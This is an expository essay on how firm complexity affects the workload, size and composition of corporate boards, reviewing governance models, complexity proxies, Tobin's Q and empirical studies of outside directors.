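# Firm complexity and the workload of outside directors

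## What outside directors do and what makes a firm complex

A board of directors is legally responsible for directing a company. Shareholders elect its members, and the board appoints a chief executive officer (CEO) to manage the business from day to day. In a large company, the board usually has around ten members and meets every month or two. Most members serve part-time, alongside other jobs or in retirement, and much of what they know about the company comes from the managers whose work they have to judge. Economists and legal scholars have long asked how well part-time directors can judge that work when the company is hard to understand. The question applies to drug developers, owners of nuclear power plants and, more recently, the companies that train the most capable AI models.

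### The board and its committees

US state law gives the board authority over the company's affairs, and the board delegates most of it to executives. Adams (2017), in *Boards, and the Directors Who Sit on Them*, lists the functions that the American Bar Association regards as the board's own. Directors choose the CEO, set his or her pay and find a replacement if necessary. They review strategy and major plans, oversee audits, risk management and legal compliance, declare dividends and decide on large transactions that go to a shareholder vote. Some of these jobs come up rarely. Among US companies in the S&P 1500 index, a forced change of CEO occurred in only 2 percent of company-years between 1997 and 2010, and only 7 percent of directors went through one. The recurring task is to judge whether the CEO should stay, which requires information that is hard to get.

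An inside director, or insider, is a board member who is an executive of the company. An outside director is a board member who is not an employee. An independent director is an outside director who has no significant business or family tie to the company. For example, a lawyer whose firm earns large fees from the company can be an outside director but not an independent one.

The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) requires most companies listed there to have a majority of independent directors. Its independence tests exclude anyone who, in the past three years, worked for the company or received more than $120,000 from it in any twelve-month period, not counting directors' fees and pensions. Owning a large block of shares does not by itself disqualify a director. The tests are less able to detect friendship with the CEO, and Adams notes that directors who pass them may still have social ties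 that weaken their monitoring.

Insiders have become scarce on US boards. Adams estimates that 48 percent of 1,684 companies had exactly one insider on the board in 2002, and 68 percent of 2,958 companies in 2009. That insider is normally the CEO, so the outside directors must evaluate the only board member who works in the business every day.

Boards do much of their work in standing committees. NYSE rules call for three of them, made up only of independent directors, although a company with a controlling shareholder may do without the second and third:

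- The audit committee oversees the financial statements, legal compliance, and the outside and internal auditors. It needs at least three members, all of them able to read accounts or ready to learn.
- The compensation committee sets the CEO's goals, judges performance against them and decides the CEO's pay.
- The nominating committee looks for new directors and oversees the evaluation of the board and of management.

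The exchange does not require a committee for technology, safety or science. A board that wants one has to set it up itself.

### Monitoring and advising

Researchers usually sort this activity into two jobs, monitoring and advising. *The determinants of board structure* (Linck, Netter and Yang, 2008) defines monitoring as scrutinizing managers to guard against harmful behavior, from shirking to fraud, and advising as helping them make good decisions about strategy. A single agenda item can call for both. When a CEO proposes to buy a competitor, directors can advise by suggesting a lower price or a better target, and monitor by asking whether the CEO mainly wants to run a bigger company.

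Monitoring and advising draw on the same limited hours, and *The Costs of Intense Board Monitoring* (Faleye, Hoitash and Hoitash, 2010) tests whether boards that concentrate on monitoring give worse advice. The two jobs can also support each other. A CEO who wants advice has a reason to share information, which directors can then use to judge the CEO. Adams reports a survey of directors of Swedish listed companies that fits this idea. Directors who saw themselves mainly as monitors felt they took less part in board discussions than those whom the CEO often asked for advice. But the survey records perceptions and cannot show which came first, since some directors may turn to monitoring because nobody consults them.

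Either job requires an outsider to learn about the company, and the time and effort this takes is the information cost. Share trading gives a rough sign of the knowledge gap between insiders and outsiders. In research that Adams summarizes, share prices reacted less favorably when outside directors bought their company's stock than when executives did, which suggests the outsiders' purchases carried less information.

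### Three kinds of complexity

*Measuring Firm Complexity* (Loughran and McDonald, 2023) distinguishes complicated things from complex ones. A car is complicated, but a person can understand it part by part, whereas traffic is complex because its behavior comes from many drivers reacting to one another. The paper's practical definition of a firm's complexity is any aspect of the firm that makes it harder to value. This is an investor's definition, and a director's position is different. A director can ask questions that an investor cannot, but also has to make decisions that an investor can leave alone, such as whether to shut a plant or fund a trial. For directors, it helps to classify complexity by the source of the difficulty.

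A firm can be complex because it is large, has many business lines, operates in many countries or has an intricate financial structure. Amazon, for example, runs an online store, rents out computing power and sells consumer devices. Directors of a complex firm spend more hours on the job because there are more units to review and more sets of law to comply with. The board needs a wide range of expertise, but experienced business people have much of it. Management's reports are harder to judge when one unit's profit covers another's losses.

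Technical complexity comes from tightly connected engineered systems whose failures are hard to foresee. A company that runs a single oil refinery can be complex in this way even if it sells few products, because its processing units share steam, power and piping. A fault in one unit can disrupt another before the operators understand what went wrong in the first. Directors may need few extra hours in a quiet year and many after a near miss. They also need someone who knows how such plants fail. Even accurate reports are hard to interpret, because ten years without an accident can reflect wide safety margins or good luck.

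Scientific complexity comes from research whose quality and outcome only specialists can judge. A small drug company with one experimental medicine may have accounts that a director can read in an hour, but it is harder to judge whether its early results justify a large trial. More reading only partly helps a layperson, the few people with the right knowledge may work for competitors, and the managers presenting the data often have their own careers at stake. The outcome may not be known for years, so a director cannot easily learn which managers' judgments to trust.

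Many companies combine these difficulties, and statistical studies rarely separate them. Markarian and Parbonetti (2007), in *Firm Complexity and Board of Director Composition*, come closest. In a sample of 150 firms from six industries, they distinguish internal complexity, measured by research and development (R&D) spending and invested capital, from external complexity, measured by business and geographic spread and industry leadership. The two were associated with different kinds of directors, which is a good reason to treat them separately. But their internal category still groups an expensive factory with a research laboratory.

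### What the usual measures capture and miss

Researchers can't observe complexity directly in thousands of companies, so they use proxies. The most common is firm size, because every listed company has a figure for it and large companies tend to be more complex. But Loughran and McDonald expect large firms to have steadier earnings and less volatile share prices, and complex firms to have the opposite. Any measure of size will also rank a small biotech company as simple, even if its business is complex.

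The number of business segments, the divisions for which a company reports separate results, seems a better measure of complexity, but managers have wide discretion over how to define them. Amazon started its cloud business in 2006 but did not report it as a separate segment until 2015. In the database that most researchers use, General Motors went from 20 geographic segments in 2013 to 2 in 2014, a far larger change than any that could plausibly have happened in the company itself. Loughran and McDonald also found that more than half of the 13,459 firms in their segment data reported a single business or operating segment in every period.

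Debt serves as a proxy for a complex financial structure and for the advice a company needs to manage it. But the ratio of debt to assets measures how much a company owes, not how complex the terms are, so a convertible bond and a plain bank loan of the same amount would look the same. *It's Complicated*, from the McCombs School of Business, describes a measure of complexity that the accounting researcher Sara Toynbee and colleagues built by training a language model on the footnotes of financial reports. Debt with less standard terms, such as bonds that convert into shares, counted as more complex, and the researchers found that such debt could help companies manage risk.

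Share-price volatility reflects how unsure investors are about a company's value, but it also reflects oil prices, interest rates and anything else that moves the stock. A more serious problem for measuring technical complexity is that a danger investors have not noticed does not affect the price until something breaks.

Researchers also measure complexity from the words in annual reports. An older method, the Fog Index, combines sentence length with the share of words of more than two syllables. It rates the typical annual report as slightly too hard for a reader with a master's degree in business. But Loughran and McDonald point out that 52 common business words, such as "company" and "financial", make up more than a quarter of the words the index counts as difficult. Newer work counts particular words, as Loughran, McDonald and Yang (2025) do in *Board Size and Firm Complexity* with terms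 such as "lawsuit" and "derivatives". According to the online research notes *Firm Complexity*, such a count can pick up passages about other companies. None of its six categories (finance, law, accounting, hedging, international business and organizational form) covers engineering or science, which is a more important limit here.

R&D spending, usually measured as a share of assets or sales (R&D intensity), is the main proxy that reflects scientific complexity at all. But it measures how much a firm spends on research, not how difficult the research is, so a carmaker refining its seats and a company editing genes may report the same ratio. Koh and Reeb (2015), in *Missing R&D*, also found that 10.5 percent of firms that reported no R&D figure still applied for and received patents, 14 times the rate among firms that reported a figure of zero. An old refinery may spend almost nothing on research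 and still be very hard to oversee.

### R&D as a sign of information cost

A larger problem is that some researchers treat R&D separately from complexity. Linck and colleagues use size, debt and business segments as signs that a company is complex and would benefit from advice, so they predict larger boards with more outsiders. They use R&D, volatility and the ratio of market to book value as signs that outsiders would find the company costly to monitor and advise, so they predict smaller boards with fewer outsiders. Coles, Daniel and Naveen (2008), in *Boards*, similarly define complex firms as large, diversified and indebted, and treat R&D-intensive firms separately, as firms where insiders' knowledge is especially important.

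| Measure | Linck and colleagues | Coles and colleagues | Markarian and Parbonetti | Loughran and McDonald |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm size | Need for advice | Need for advice | Not a measure of complexity | Distinct from complexity |
| Business segments | Need for advice | Need for advice | External complexity | Flawed measure of complexity |
| R&D spending | Cost of monitoring and advising | Importance of insiders' knowledge | Internal complexity | Not among their measures |
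| Share-price volatility | Cost of monitoring and advising | Not part of the division | Not a measure of complexity | A result of complexity |

Findings about "complex firms" in this literature are therefore often about conglomerates and other large, indebted companies, and may not hold for a laboratory with two hundred employees. A research-intensive company with a small board may still need a great deal of advice but have trouble finding outsiders who can give it at a reasonable cost. A statistical link between R&D and board size shows only the net effect of the need for advice and the difficulty of getting it from outsiders. Linck and colleagues warn that their variables can stand for different things and that individual results can be interpreted in other ways.

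### Workload per director and the number of boards

A director can be short of time because of the workload at one company or because they sit on several boards. The workload at a company depends on how much there is to learn and decide, how many directors share the work, and how the committees divide it. A director with one demanding seat can have less time to spare than one with light duties on four boards.

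The first kind of load grows when a board has few independent directors to fill its committee seats. Suppose a board has three committees of three members each, and only independent directors may serve. Nine independent directors can take one seat each, but if there are only five, some must sit on at least two committees. A board is internally busy when most of its independent directors serve on at least two of the audit, compensation and nominating committees. Adding independent directors can reduce each one's committee work, but every new member still has to learn the company well enough to vote on its affairs.

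Stock exchange rules are more precise about directors' outside commitments than about the demands of the company itself. If an audit committee member serves on the audit committees of more than three public companies, the NYSE requires the board to determine that this will not impair the member's service, and to disclose that determination. The rules' only guidance on the company's own demands is a general caution that audit work takes time. A company's complexity mainly affects this second workload, which is less visible and which a count of directorships does not measure.

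### Tobin's Q and endogeneity

Researchers need a measure of success to compare how well different boards serve their companies. Many use Tobin's Q, named after the economist James Tobin. Q was originally the market value of a firm's assets divided by the cost of replacing them. Tobin used it to explain investment, reasoning that a firm with a Q above 1 should keep investing until the ratio falls back to 1. Bartlett and Partnoy (2018) recount in *The Misuse of Tobin's Q* that scholars of law and finance turned this into a simpler ratio, market value divided by the book value in the company's accounts, and began using it to measure company performance.

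The simpler ratio is least reliable for research companies. US accounting rules make firms deduct most R&D as a cost in the year they spend the money, so book value leaves out most of the knowledge it produces. Suppose a company has spent $50 million on research, owns $20 million of cash and equipment, and has a market value of $100 million. Its Q is 5. If the accounts recorded the research as an asset at cost, its Q would be about 1.4, though its board and prospects would be the same. Bartlett and Partnoy also reran an influential governance study and found that its results did not hold with another version of Q. They argue that scholars should stop using the simple ratio to measure firm value. A more modest conclusion is that Q is of some use for comparing similar firms but of little use for comparing research-intensive firms with others.

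Even with a better measure, endogeneity would remain a problem. Firms choose their boards, so a link between boards and results need not be cause and effect. One theory that Linck and colleagues draw on predicts that companies add outside directors after performing poorly. If they do, outside directors will be associated with poor results without having caused them. A third factor can also affect both boards and results. For example, large, mature companies tend to have big boards, and they may also have a low Q because investors expect them to grow slowly.

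The cleanest test would assign directors to companies at random. Adams explains that this is hardly possible, and that it would prove little even if it were, because the companies and directors willing to take part would probably differ from the rest. She thinks it is unrealistic to expect statistical methods to eliminate the bias, although several methods combined with good theory can make a solid case. Linck and colleagues face the same problem in their own data, where companies whose managers own many shares have fewer outside directors. Ownership may already give those managers reason to look after shareholders, or powerful managers may pick boards that will leave them alone.

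## Theories of how complexity changes the work of a board

Because firms choose their boards, economists who model boards usually start by asking which board shareholders would want when some directors know the business well but have their own interests, and others share the shareholders' interests but know little about the company. Three models from the mid-2000s differ on the answer. None includes complexity as a variable, so applying them means deciding what complexity changes. It could make insiders' knowledge more valuable, harder for outsiders to acquire, or more likely to be held only by the CEO. Management scholars worry instead that part-time directors could not absorb enough about a large company even if its managers hid nothing.

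### Insiders who compete for the top job

*Determinants of Board Size and Composition* (Raheja 2005) models a board that approves investment projects and picks the next CEO. Inside directors know how good the projects are, but their interests differ from those of shareholders. Outside directors want what shareholders want and can check a project at a cost. In summarizing the model, *A Theory of Board Control and Size* (Harris and Raviv 2005) explains that this cost is prohibitive unless at least one insider reveals something first.

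Executives on the board share information with outside directors because they want to become CEO. Suppose a CEO proposes a new factory, and the heads of manufacturing and finance, who both sit on the board, know that the sales forecast is inflated. If one of them tells the outside directors, they can check the forecast, reject the factory and favor the executive who told them when they choose the next CEO. Each executive also has to worry that the other will speak first.

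Adding an insider to the board increases competition for the top job, and so the incentive to be candid, but it also gives managers more influence over which projects go ahead. Adding an outsider offsets that influence, but outsiders have more trouble coordinating as their number grows, which in the model makes it harder for them to become informed. Companies with the worst conflicts of interest may therefore have larger boards and lower performance than similar companies, even though the larger boards did not cause the lower performance.

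If complexity makes projects harder to check, an insider's candor is more valuable and an additional outsider is less valuable, so the best board has a higher share of insiders. Linck and colleagues used similar reasoning to predict fewer outsiders at research-intensive companies. But the mechanism works only if several insiders hope to be promoted, and on most US boards the only insider is now the CEO, who already has the top job. Executives without board seats can still brief the directors, and those who hope to succeed the CEO may welcome the chance, but a powerful CEO has a lot of influence over the agenda.

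### Who should make the decision

In Raheja's model the insiders hold the key information. Harris and Raviv, whose paper appeared in the *Review of Financial Studies* in 2008, assume instead that each side knows something the other does not. The board has to choose the scale of the business. The best scale is the sum of two numbers, one that insiders know and one that outsiders can find out, and profit falls with the square of the error:

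profit = highest possible profit − (chosen scale − best scale)²

At a drug company, for example, the insiders' number might reflect how much its laboratories can handle, and the outsiders' number might reflect how insurers will react to the price. Insiders also like running a bigger company, so even with full information they would choose a scale that is too large by a fixed amount, which is called their bias.

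Insiders learn their number in the course of their work, but outsiders have to study to learn theirs. Harris and Raviv give the example of a finance professor who understands investment decisions better than the managers do but must still work hard to apply that knowledge to a particular company. They interpret the cost of this effort as the firm's uniqueness, or how hard it is to adapt general business lessons to it. This is the model's closest equivalent to scientific or technical complexity.

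Insiders and outside directors don't tell each other everything. If outside directors believed every report, insiders would exaggerate to get a bigger company. In equilibrium, insiders can credibly report only a range. The ranges are wider when insiders are more biased toward a bigger company, and with enough bias the report conveys no information.

Whoever controls the board can make the decision or hand it to the other side. A calculation with the model's formulas shows how outsiders with no information of their own should choose. Suppose the insiders' number could lie anywhere in a range 12 units wide. If the insiders' bias is 2, outsiders lose 2², or 4, by letting them decide and an average of 7 by deciding after hearing the insiders' rough report, so they should hand over the decision. If the bias is 4, outsiders lose 16 by letting insiders decide. The report is now useless, but outsiders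 who assume the midpoint lose an average of only 12, so they should keep the decision. A more complex company would have a wider range, which strengthens the case for letting insiders decide even if they are no less biased.

Control matters even though either side can delegate, because the side in control delegates less often than would be best for profits. Harris and Raviv find that shareholders do better with outsiders in control when the two sides' information is about equally important. Insider control is at least as good when the insiders' information is "critical", which requires it to be worth more than six times as much as the outsiders' information and more than the cost of the bias. Insider control can also make outsiders work harder, because insiders never delegate a decision to outsiders who have not done the work, whereas outsiders in control can decide without doing it.

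The model also implies a limit on how many outsiders are useful. If each of n outsiders learns the outsiders' number with probability e, and they share what they learn, the chance that at least one of them knows it is 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ. But a director's own study matters only if nobody else has learned the number, which happens with probability (1 − e)ⁿ⁻¹. If e is 0.3, this probability is 70 percent with one colleague and 4 percent with nine, so directors on larger boards study less.

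The best number of outsiders rises with the value of what they can learn, so a conglomerate that needs outside knowledge should have more of them. A very unusual company can take so much effort to study that no outsider tries, and adding more outsiders does nothing. Complexity can therefore make boards larger or smaller. Harris and Raviv also show that larger boards can be associated with lower profits when neither causes the other, which matters for statistical tests of these theories.

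### Why a chief executive may keep quiet

The insiders in Harris and Raviv's model exaggerate because they want a bigger company. *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (Adams and Ferreira, 2005; published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2007) studies a CEO who may tell the directors nothing, because the directors who give advice can also overrule the CEO.

Events in the model take place in this order:

1. Shareholders elect a board with a degree of independence, I, between 0 and 1.
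2. The CEO learns which set of projects is worth investigating and decides whether to tell the board. Sometimes the board finds out anyway.
3. Directors have time to investigate only one set of projects, so they learn nothing useful if they do not know which one to look at.
4. The board decides how hard to monitor. Its effort sets the probability that it can impose its own choice of project.
5. If the board fails to impose its choice, it advises the CEO, who then decides.

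In this model, the CEO's favorite project differs from the shareholders' by an amount g, and the CEO also values being in control, by an amount b. Monitoring is easier for a more independent board, and I measures that independence. A board without the CEO's information chooses a monitoring intensity of I × g², because it can correct only the CEO's bias. An informed board chooses I × (σ² + g²), where σ² is the uncertainty that would remain if the board only gave advice. Some uncertainty would remain because the board slants its advice to steer the CEO. If the CEO shares information, the board gives better advice but also increases its monitoring by I × σ².

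When b is larger than σ², the CEO shares information only if the board's independence is no higher than

(1/12 − σ²) ÷ (σ² × (b − σ²)),

where 1/12 is the uncertainty without useful advice. If g is 0.05, for example, advice cuts the uncertainty from 0.083 to 0.016. A CEO with a b of 5 will then confide in a board with independence of up to 0.85, and one with a b of 10 only up to 0.42. Nobody can measure b on this scale, so the numbers are not estimates for real companies. They show that a CEO who cares twice as much about control tolerates about half as much independence.

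Shareholders should choose a fully independent board if the CEO would confide in it. Otherwise they must choose between a friendlier board that the CEO confides in and a tough board that often lacks the facts. Adams and Ferreira prove that the tough board is never better when the CEO is likely enough to be the only one with the information. Complexity plausibly raises that likelihood, so this result is the strongest theoretical argument against strict independence at companies that are hard to understand.

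The argument depends on the CEO controlling what the board hears. Directors who can question engineers, internal auditors or outside specialists rely less on what the CEO tells them. The argument also requires that contracts cannot punish a CEO for hiding information. Adams and Ferreira assume this because part-time directors may not know what information they need, which is more convincing for a gene-therapy laboratory than for a chain of shoe shops. Independence in the model means willingness to monitor, which stock exchange tests do not measure, so requiring more formally independent directors may not have the effect the model predicts.

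One solution is to separate advising from monitoring. In several European countries, a management board runs the company and a supervisory board oversees it. When the advisers are not the monitors, the CEO can speak freely to the advisers, and making the supervisory board more independent does not reduce the quality of advice. A US audit committee partly separates the two jobs within a single board. But a single board reaches the best outcome for shareholders in more cases than a dual board does.

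### Limits on what part-time directors can absorb

In all three models, directors can use information as soon as they obtain it. Boivie, Bednar, Aguilera and colleagues (2016) drop that assumption in *Are Boards Designed to Fail?*, treating a board as a group whose members must obtain information, process it and share it with one another. After reviewing almost 300 research articles, they conclude that boards at most large corporations are unlikely to be able to monitor managers continuously, even if every director is qualified and motivated, and that some companies may be "too big to monitor".

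They identify ten barriers:

- For individual directors, the barriers are the demands of their other jobs, the complexity of those jobs and their lack of similarity to the company's business.
- For the board as a group, they are large size, infrequent meetings, diverse backgrounds, a habit of deferring to the CEO and the CEO's own power.
- At the level of the firm, they are size and complexity, by which the researchers mean many products and many countries.

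Some of these barriers can also help a board. Directors with different backgrounds, for example, consider more alternatives but may take longer to trust one another. A board can also face several barriers at once. In FM magazine's *Overcoming barriers to effective board oversight* (2016), Boivie, Bednar and Aguilera describe General Electric in 2015, when it had revenue of $117 billion, more than 300,000 employees and businesses ranging from aviation to water treatment. Its part-time directors attended 13 board meetings that year. A director who understood the jet engine business would still have had to evaluate the lending and medical scanner businesses.

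The review is persuasive about the obstacles, but its conclusion that monitoring is implausible is a judgment. Much of the evidence concerns one barrier at a time, and no study in the review could compare real boards with boards free of all ten barriers. The firm-level barriers also reflect only organizational complexity. For a company with one reactor or one experimental drug, the barrier that fits best is a director-level one, since a director's previous career may have had little in common with the business.

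Khanna, Jones and Boivie (2014), in *Director human capital, information processing demands, and board effectiveness*, connect that barrier with the time directors have. They argue that education and experience help a director understand a company, but that other jobs and boards compete for the director's attention and can cancel the benefit. For example, a retired plant manager and the sitting CEO of an engineering group might both understand a refinery's safety report, but the CEO may contribute less, even with a better résumé, if a crisis at the group takes up the week before the meeting. A board that recruits the most accomplished people it can find may therefore gain less than their biographies suggest. The mix of roles also matters, and *Are corporate board members too busy to do their jobs well*, from the Journal of Management Studies, recommends that directors balance their roles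 across boards.

Another theory is more optimistic, because it requires only a few good monitors. Hambrick, Misangyi and Park (2015), in *The Quad Model for Identifying a Corporate Director's Potential for Effective Monitoring*, argue that to monitor effectively, a single director must have independence, expertise in the relevant field, enough time and attention, and motivation. A board has no effective monitor if these qualities are split between, for example, an independent lawyer who has no time and a motivated scientist who owes the CEO a favor. Hambrick and colleagues predict that one director with all four qualities will do more to prevent failures in that field than the usual features of board structure, and that two will do better still because they can support each other.

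Directors with all four qualities can be scarce. If half of all outside directors have each quality, and the qualities are unrelated, one director in 16 has all four. A board of ten outsiders then has a 48 percent chance of including at least one. If only one in ten has the necessary expertise, as might be true in a narrow science, the chance falls to 12 percent. A company that works in several difficult fields needs such a director for each, and the rest of the board can still outvote a lone expert. No one has yet tested the theory directly.

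Even a board full of experts has to fit its discussions into a few meetings a year. In *Board Overload*, Shapira, Eckstein and Shillo (2026) distinguish information overload, when a director has more to read and understand than he or she can manage, from agenda overload, when the board has more to discuss than its meetings can hold. Better briefing papers and more expertise help with information overload, but they do not add meeting time. One director told them that out of ten issues, three get proper attention and the rest are dropped or dealt with on the sidelines of the meeting.

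Shapira and colleagues consider agenda overload the more serious problem today. Their evidence is mainly interviews and surveys of practitioners, which show how directors experience the work better than they show which decisions suffer. Which problem is more serious probably also depends on the kind of complexity. A conglomerate's board has many subjects to cover, so it runs out of time first. A small biotech company's board may have only one important decision to make all year, and its directors can discuss it for a whole day and still be unable to judge the data.

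Adding insiders to a board would reduce information overload, because they already know the company, but might make agenda overload worse. Insiders depend on the CEO and often have pay tied to short-term results, so Shapira and colleagues expect them to give low priority to criticism of the CEO and to distant risks. If a board adds specialist outsiders, other directors may defer to them, for example to a cybersecurity expert on anything to do with computers, and stop asking their own questions.

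### Rare decisions and concentrated attention

Boivie, Bednar and Aguilera, who share this pessimism, also provide part of the main reply to it. They write in FM magazine that boards can overcome the barriers in short bursts, when directors can set aside other work and concentrate on one question, such as whether to make an acquisition or how to replace the CEO. Directors can also give useful advice at other times. Carrier Management's *How effective is a board of directors at overseeing company executives?* (2016) quotes Boivie as saying that shareholders can still count on a board to fire the CEO if the company does very poorly, but should not expect it to police executives.

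If that is right, someone else has to watch continuously. Conversable Economist's *Corporate boards stop expecting the impossible* (2016) suggests relying more on auditors, investors, lenders, regulators and the press. In Esade's *Are boards of directors incompetent?*, Aguilera raises the possibility of having some directors whose only role is to assess management. This resembles the separation of roles that Adams and Ferreira analyze, although Aguilera's reason is that the jobs demand different skills and kinds of attention.

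Hambrick and colleagues are less willing to give up on board monitoring, because outsiders such as journalists and investors usually watch from a distance and react late. They cite research in which journalists were the first to detect 29 percent of the major corporate frauds studied, and ask why the boards had not spotted them sooner. The journalists' success shows that useful information was available, but a director with many other subjects to follow might not have picked it out in advance.

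Directors also need something to alert them before they can concentrate their attention on a problem. A takeover offer comes with a deadline and poor results show up in the accounts, but the board may never hear about a slowly corroding pipe. Relying on concentrated attention therefore works better for large financial decisions than for technical dangers that build up unnoticed. Even in an acquisition, directors may have plenty of time but depend on a CEO who wants the deal. Boards also get little practice at some of these decisions, such as forcing out a CEO, because they rarely come up.

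### A worked example: how many directors to catch a problem

The following example is an illustration with invented numbers. A company has a hidden problem, and each outside director spots it with probability p, independently of the others. If everyone misses it, the company loses L. Directors also have to coordinate, which costs 1 for each pair of them. A board of n outsiders has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so its expected cost is

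L × (1 − p)ⁿ + n(n − 1)/2.

With L = 100 and p = 0.3, six directors all miss the problem 12 percent of the time. The expected loss is 11.8 and coordination costs 15, for a total of 26.8. The total is almost the same with five directors and rises to 29.2 with seven. The table gives the best number of directors for this case and two harder ones.

| Chance that one director spots the problem (p) | Loss if all miss it (L) | Best number of outsiders | Problems caught |
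|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 100 | 6 | 88% |
| 0.1 | 100 | 6 | 47% |
| 0.1 | 300 | 11 | 69% |

The best number of directors stays at six when the problem is harder to spot, because two effects nearly cancel. When p is 0.1, the sixth director catches a smaller share of what the other five miss, but the other five miss much more. The sixth director saves 5.0 in the easier case and 5.9 in the harder one, and costs 5 in both. Two companies can therefore both have the best number of directors, six, while one board catches almost twice as many problems as the other, and a researcher who only counted directors would not see the difference.

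Higher stakes justify a larger board, but even 11 directors miss almost a third of the problems. If problems are extremely hard to see, adding directors stops being worthwhile. At p = 0.01 and L = 100, the best board has one director, who will almost certainly miss a given problem.

Several of the example's assumptions favor large boards. The example leaves out false alarms and assumes that one director who sees the problem can persuade the rest. It also keeps p fixed, whereas directors in Harris and Raviv's model study less when there are more of them. If p fell from 0.3 to 0.2 as a board grew from four outsiders to six, the share of problems caught would fall from 76 to 74 percent. The coordination cost of 1 per pair is arbitrary, and a higher one would make the best board smaller.

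The most important assumption is that directors' errors are independent. In practice, directors read the same papers from the same managers, and they may all defer to the same specialist. Suppose that half of all problems cannot be spotted from the material management supplies, and that each director has a 0.6 chance of spotting any of the others. A single director still catches 30 percent of all problems, as in the first row of the table. But six directors now catch only 50 percent instead of 88, and with L = 100 the best number of directors falls to three, who catch 47 percent.

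Doubling that board from three directors to six would raise the share of problems it catches by only 3 percentage points. If the three directors instead had a source of information outside management that halved the share of invisible problems, they would catch 70 percent of all problems.

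## Statistical studies of board size and composition in complex firms

In theory, complexity can make a board larger or smaller, so researchers need data to tell which effect is stronger. But for years, most researchers asked whether small boards were better for every company. *Higher Market Valuation of Companies with a Small Board of Directors* (Yermack, 1996) studied 452 large US industrial companies from 1984 to 1991 and found that those with larger boards had a lower Tobin's Q. Later researchers asked whether complex firms are an exception, and whether board size affects a company's value at all.

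### The case for small boards

Applying the idea that large groups coordinate badly, the finance scholar Michael Jensen wrote in 1993 that boards with more than seven or eight members are less likely to function well. Yermack's study gave this view statistical support, and *Does Board Size Matter?* (Jenter, Schmid and Urban, 2023) lists studies that found negative links between board size and performance in Finland, Switzerland, Singapore and several other countries. Exceptions include South Korea, where the link was not significant, and Australia, where it was positive.

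In *Boards*, Coles, Daniel and Naveen explained the US pattern differently. They studied S&P 1500 companies from 1992 to 2001 and found a U-shaped relation between Q and board size, with the highest values at companies with very small or very large boards. The U-shape came from mixing two kinds of company. Q fell with board size among simple firms and rose with it among complex firms, meaning large, diversified and indebted ones. The number of outside directors accounted for the relation.

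An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose simple firms have five to nine directors, and their average Q falls from 2.0 to 1.6 over that range. Complex firms have ten to fourteen, and their average Q rises from 1.6 to 2.0. A chart of all the firms would be U-shaped, but a simple firm with nine directors would gain nothing by adding five more.

If this is right, a limit of seven or eight directors would harm the companies that most need advice. The result depends on complex firms having larger boards, which is easier to test than the effect on value.

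### How boards grow with the business

The broadest evidence comes from Linck and colleagues, who studied 6,931 US companies from 1990 to 2004. The average board had 7.5 members, 34 percent of them insiders. Boards averaged 5.9 members, 42 percent of them insiders, in the smallest fifth of companies by market value, and 10.0 members, 27 percent of them insiders, in the largest fifth.

Large companies differ from small ones in many ways, so Linck and colleagues used regression, a method that estimates how boards differ between companies that are alike in every measured respect but one. The table gives examples based on their estimates. The researchers counted every director who was not an executive as an outside director, so the outside directors in the last column were not necessarily independent under stock exchange rules.

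| Difference between two otherwise similar companies | Difference in board size | Difference in share of outside directors |
|---|---|---|
| Market value ten times as large | 1.2 more directors | 3.9 percentage points higher |
| Four business segments instead of one | 0.4 more | 1.4 points higher |
| Debt equal to half of assets instead of none | 0.3 more | 1.3 points higher |
| Market value of shares five times book value instead of equal to it | 0.3 fewer | 1.6 points lower |
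| Monthly share-price volatility of 25 percent instead of 10 | 0.1 fewer | No significant difference |
| R&D equal to 20 percent of assets instead of none | No significant difference | 0.7 points higher |

The first three rows support the claim that complex firms have larger boards with more outsiders, but the differences are small. A company would have about two more directors than another if it were ten times as valuable, had four businesses instead of one and owed half the value of its assets. The regression accounts for 44 percent of the variation in board size but only 17 percent of the variation in the share of outsiders. Who sits on a board seems to depend heavily on things that are hard to measure, such as personal relationships and the company's history.

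These estimates mainly compare different companies, so they do not show whether a company adds directors as it becomes more complex. In *The determinants of corporate board size and composition*, Boone, Field and colleagues (2007) followed companies that went public between 1988 and 1992 for ten years after their listing. The average board grew from 6.2 to 7.5 members, while the share of insiders fell from 38 to 26 percent. This implies that the average number of outside directors rose from about 3.8 to about 5.6, while the number of insiders fell slightly. Boards became larger and more independent as companies grew and diversified.

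Boone and colleagues also found that the costs and benefits of monitoring a company helped explain the size of its board but not its independence. Boards were less independent where the CEO had more influence. A young company with many insiders on its board may therefore need their knowledge, or its founder may prefer working with them, and researchers cannot tell which from the share of insiders alone.

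For *Determinants of the Size and Structure of Corporate Boards* (2008), Lehn, Patro and Zhao recorded the boards of 82 US companies every five years from 1935 to 2000. All of the companies, which included General Electric, Coca-Cola and Tootsie Roll, survived the whole period. The researchers compared each company with itself at other times, so lasting differences between companies, such as a tradition of family control, cannot explain the results. A company's board was larger when the company was worth more and when it operated in more US states. The number of unrelated businesses it owned made no clear difference to board size.

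Boards also grew when companies made more acquisitions than divestitures, and then lost slightly more than half of that growth over the next five years. Lehn and colleagues suggest that a merger temporarily increases the need for monitoring and advice. Directors of the acquired company may also receive seats as part of the deal and leave a few years later.

Lehn and colleagues chose surviving companies because these are likely to have suitable boards. This excluded any company that failed because of its board, so the results describe how successful companies behave but don't show that their boards made them successful.

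Large companies still have larger boards. The Conference Board's *Board Practices and Composition* (2025) attributes the gap in board size between the S&P 500 and the much broader Russell 3000 to the larger companies' more complex operations, more international business and heavier regulatory demands.

### Different outsiders for different kinds of complexity

Counts of outsiders treat a retired senator and an investment banker as interchangeable. Markarian and Parbonetti instead sorted directors by what they could contribute. Their 150 companies came from three high-technology industries and three others, and the data covered 2003 to 2005. They classified 4,408 directors, which works out at about ten per company per year, so the total probably includes many people more than once. Besides insiders, they used three types:

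- Business experts have experience of running other companies.
- Support specialists know a particular field that companies need help with, such as law or banking.
- Community influentials have standing and contacts outside business, as politicians and community leaders do.

Externally complex companies, which operated in more businesses and regions or led their industry, had more community influentials and fewer insiders on their boards. Markarian and Parbonetti expected this because such companies need help dealing with an uncertain political environment. Internally complex companies, which spent more on research or had more capital invested, had fewer community influentials and more insiders and support specialists. The researchers reason that knowledge of complicated internal work is hard to pass on to outsiders.

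They had also expected externally complex companies to have more business experts on their boards, but neither kind of complexity explained the number. This may be because almost every board wants experienced executives, whatever the company does.

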